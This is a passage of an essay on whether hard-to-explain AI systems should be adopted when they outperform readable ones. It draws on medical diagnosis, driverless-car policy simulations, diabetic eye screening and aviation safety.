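The philosopher Alex John London (2019) objects on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. They accept such treatments because trials show a benefit. London thinks diagnostic models should be judged the same way, and that demanding an explanation can harm patients if it makes the model less accurate. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. They agree with Rudin that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, but they recommend thorough testing instead of readable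 models.

The comparison with aspirin is limited because a trial in one place shows less about a model than about a drug. Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on the local cameras, patients and records. When a readable model performs as well as an unreadable one, following Rudin's rule loses no accuracy and makes errors easier to find. If the unreadable model is clearly better, as it probably is for images, its users have to rely on local testing and continued monitoring to find errors they cannot find by reading the model.

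### What does it cost to refuse a better system?

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that safety-critical work requires guarantees beyond measured performance. At a minimum, a model must be accurate in its intended use and always give the same output for the same input. He argues that today's most capable models cannot guarantee this, and cites as one example the Waymo cars that stopped in the streets of San Francisco when a power cut in December 2025 switched off the traffic lights. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in neuro-symbolic AI.

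No doctor or driver could give such a guarantee either. If regulators demand one from a machine, patients and passengers stay with whatever they have now, which may be worse. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves simulated American road deaths under different policies for introducing driverless cars. Allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. This result depends on the cars improving through use and on early crashes not turning the public against them.

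Eye screening offers more direct evidence. Many patients never see a specialist, so a device that is less sensitive than a specialist can still find more cases by reaching more people. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) studied 164 young people with diabetes. Within six months, everyone offered an AI examination during a regular visit had completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a specialist who detects 95% of cases but sees only half the patients finds 95 cases, while a device that detects 87% and reaches 90% of patients finds about 157.

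The argument is much weaker where current practice is already very safe. By the National Academies' figures, someone who took one commercial jet flight a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A learned flight controller could improve little on that record, and even a small new fault, shared by every aircraft with the same software, could kill more people than the controller was likely to save.
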